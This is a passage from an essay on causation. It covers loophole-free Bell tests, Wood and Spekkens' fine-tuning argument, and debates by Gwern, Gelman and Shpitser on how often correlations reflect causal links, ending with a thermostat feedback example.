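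In 2015 Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft closed both loopholes in the same experiment. They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, far enough that light could not travel between them during a measurement, and counted every trial in which the electrons had become entangled. In 245 trials they found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. With so few trials, a common cause would produce a result at least this strong with a probability of up to about 4%. The same year, groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, published tests with light particles in which this probability was far smaller. In 2023 Simon Storz and colleagues in Zurich used superconducting circuits 30 metres apart and found S = 2.075, with a standard error of 0.003.

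A common cause might still have influenced the choice of settings. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues used the colour of light from distant quasars to choose the settings, and found that S still exceeded 2. A common cause of both the settings and the results would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago. The experiment did not close the detection loophole, but it makes an accidental influence on the settings hard to believe.

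### Which assumption to give up

The derivation of the limit uses several assumptions, at least one of which must be false. One is locality, which means Bob's choice of setting doesn't affect Alice's result. In Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions, locality is false and influences can travel faster than light. Another assumption is that the hidden instructions are independent of the settings. Some physicists deny this, proposing either that a cause in the distant past fixes both or that the choice of setting influences the instructions backwards in time.

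We can also keep the source as the common cause and deny that it has to screen off the results, much as in Cartwright's factory. The correlation then remains even when we know everything about the cause, so we lose part of what Reichenbach wanted from an explanation. Finally, the derivation assumes that each measurement has a single result, which the many-worlds interpretation denies.

The derivation uses one common cause for all four combinations of settings, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each combination could have a different one. Such explanations can reproduce the results if each cause only has to be independent of the settings whose correlation it explains. They fail if we also require locality at the level of the hidden causes and independence between every combination of causes and settings. Nobody can check these requirements without observing the hidden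 causes, so the encyclopedia concludes that the experiments are not strictly empirical evidence against Reichenbach's principle.

This is logically fair, but Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens identified a problem with hidden influences in 2015. Alice's results alone never reveal which setting Bob chose. If they did, Bob could send her messages faster than light. Suppose his setting nevertheless affects her result. For example, a hidden coin could be flipped for each pair of particles, with heads giving Alice +1 when Bob uses his first setting and −1 when he uses his second, and tails doing the opposite. If the coin is exactly fair, Alice gets +1 half the time whatever Bob does, so the influence stays hidden. Any bias would expose it. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, she gets +1 on 51% of trials with his first setting and 49% with his second, and Bob can send a message by switching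 between them.

Wood and Spekkens proved that every classical causal model that reproduces the quantum correlations needs fine-tuning of this kind, including models in which a common cause affects the settings or the settings affect the past. Their argument relies on faithfulness, the principle that variables are independent because of the causal structure and not because influences happen to cancel exactly. Supporters of Bohmian mechanics can answer that the exact balance has a physical explanation, since particles may settle into it as a gas settles into an even temperature. The proof doesn't refute that answer, but anyone who proposes a hidden influence now has to explain the exact cancellation that hides it.

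### How often is a correlation a direct effect?

Few researchers work with entangled particles, and they can often allow for trends and selection. The essay *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* attributes a correlation that remains to some fairly short causal chain, provided that the statistics were done correctly, though its author concedes that there may be no complete checklist for doing so. One reader pointed out that humans and jellyfish use the same building blocks in their DNA because of an extremely long line of inheritance, and the author accepted this as an exception to the claim that the chain is short.

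Gelman points out in *Correlation does not even imply correlation* that a correlation in a sample, even a statistically significant one, may not hold in the population. A researcher looking for a particular pattern can choose among many variables and report a pair that matches, and an automatic search through millions of queries can also find such a pair.

With enough data, even seemingly arbitrary variables can turn out to be correlated. Gwern's *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* cites samples of 50,000 and 57,000 people in which the psychologist Paul Meehl found such correlations. In a sample of 57,000, a correlation of 0.01 is more than twice its standard error, although it accounts for only 0.01% of the variance. If nearly everything correlates with everything else, learning that two variables have some causal connection is not very informative. People who want to change something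 need to know whether one of the variables affects the other.

Gwern argues that when two variables are correlated, usually neither causes the other. X can cause Y directly in only one way, while hundreds of other variables might affect both, so a common cause should get more than the one-third probability it would have if X causing Y, Y causing X and a common cause were equally likely. Gwern conjectures that as a causal network grows, correlations multiply much faster than causal relationships, so the share of correlated pairs in which one variable affects the other shrinks towards zero.

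Whether this happens depends on the shape of the network. If one variable affects ten others that do not affect one another, all 55 pairs among the eleven variables can correlate, but one variable affects the other in only 10 of them. With a hundred effects instead of ten, the share of causal pairs falls from 18% to 2%. If the eleven variables instead form a chain in which each affects the next, all 55 pairs are causal and can correlate, although the links between distant variables may be weak. Gwern acknowledges being unable to prove the conjecture and doubts whether it is right.

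Ilya Shpitser, a causality researcher whom Gwern asked to comment, confirmed that a network has far more paths that can produce a correlation than paths along which one variable affects the other. This supports the intuition, but it doesn't show that most correlated pairs lack a causal link. In a network of four variables where each affects all the later ones, one direct path connects the third to the fourth, and four other paths connect them through their common causes. Changing the third would still change the fourth, but the indirect paths make the correlation a bad measure of how much. Shpitser says that a strong common cause often hides a weak causal link.

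The correlation between HIV and Kaposi's sarcoma fits Shpitser's description better than Gwern's, because it came from both a shared route of infection and a real effect. The sarcoma is caused by another virus that spreads in similar ways to HIV, so Gwern lists the belief that HIV causes it among the errors that correlations produce. But HIV also greatly raises the risk in people who carry the other virus.

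The best way to measure how often correlations mislead would be to choose a large set of them in advance and test each with a randomised experiment. Gwern found few such comparisons. In one from 1987, Thomas Fraker and Rebecca Maynard compared ordinary statistical estimates of a US jobs programme's effects with experimental results. By Gwern's rough count, 0 of 12 estimates came close to the experimental result for one group of participants and 4 of 12 for another. That is a poor record, but it comes from one old study, and an estimate can be badly wrong about the size of an effect even when the effect exists.

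The share of correlations that are causal is also a poor starting point for judging a particular one, because researchers don't choose pairs of variables at random. They may know which variable came first, or have a plausible mechanism. The strength of the correlation matters too, as Gwern agrees, because a strong one is harder to explain by a common cause. Cornfield made that argument precise for smoking with his inequality. But Gelman worries that researchers who choose pairs because they hope to find an effect may also choose the analysis that shows one.

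The absence of a correlation isn't reliable evidence that there is no causal link, either. A thermostat turns up the heating whenever the weather gets colder, so the indoor temperature hardly changes and may have almost no correlation with the fuel burned, even though burning fuel warms the house. The fuel burned correlates strongly with the outdoor temperature, which it doesn't affect. Feedback of this kind is common in living things and machines, and it produces the near-perfect cancellation that the faithfulness assumption rules out.
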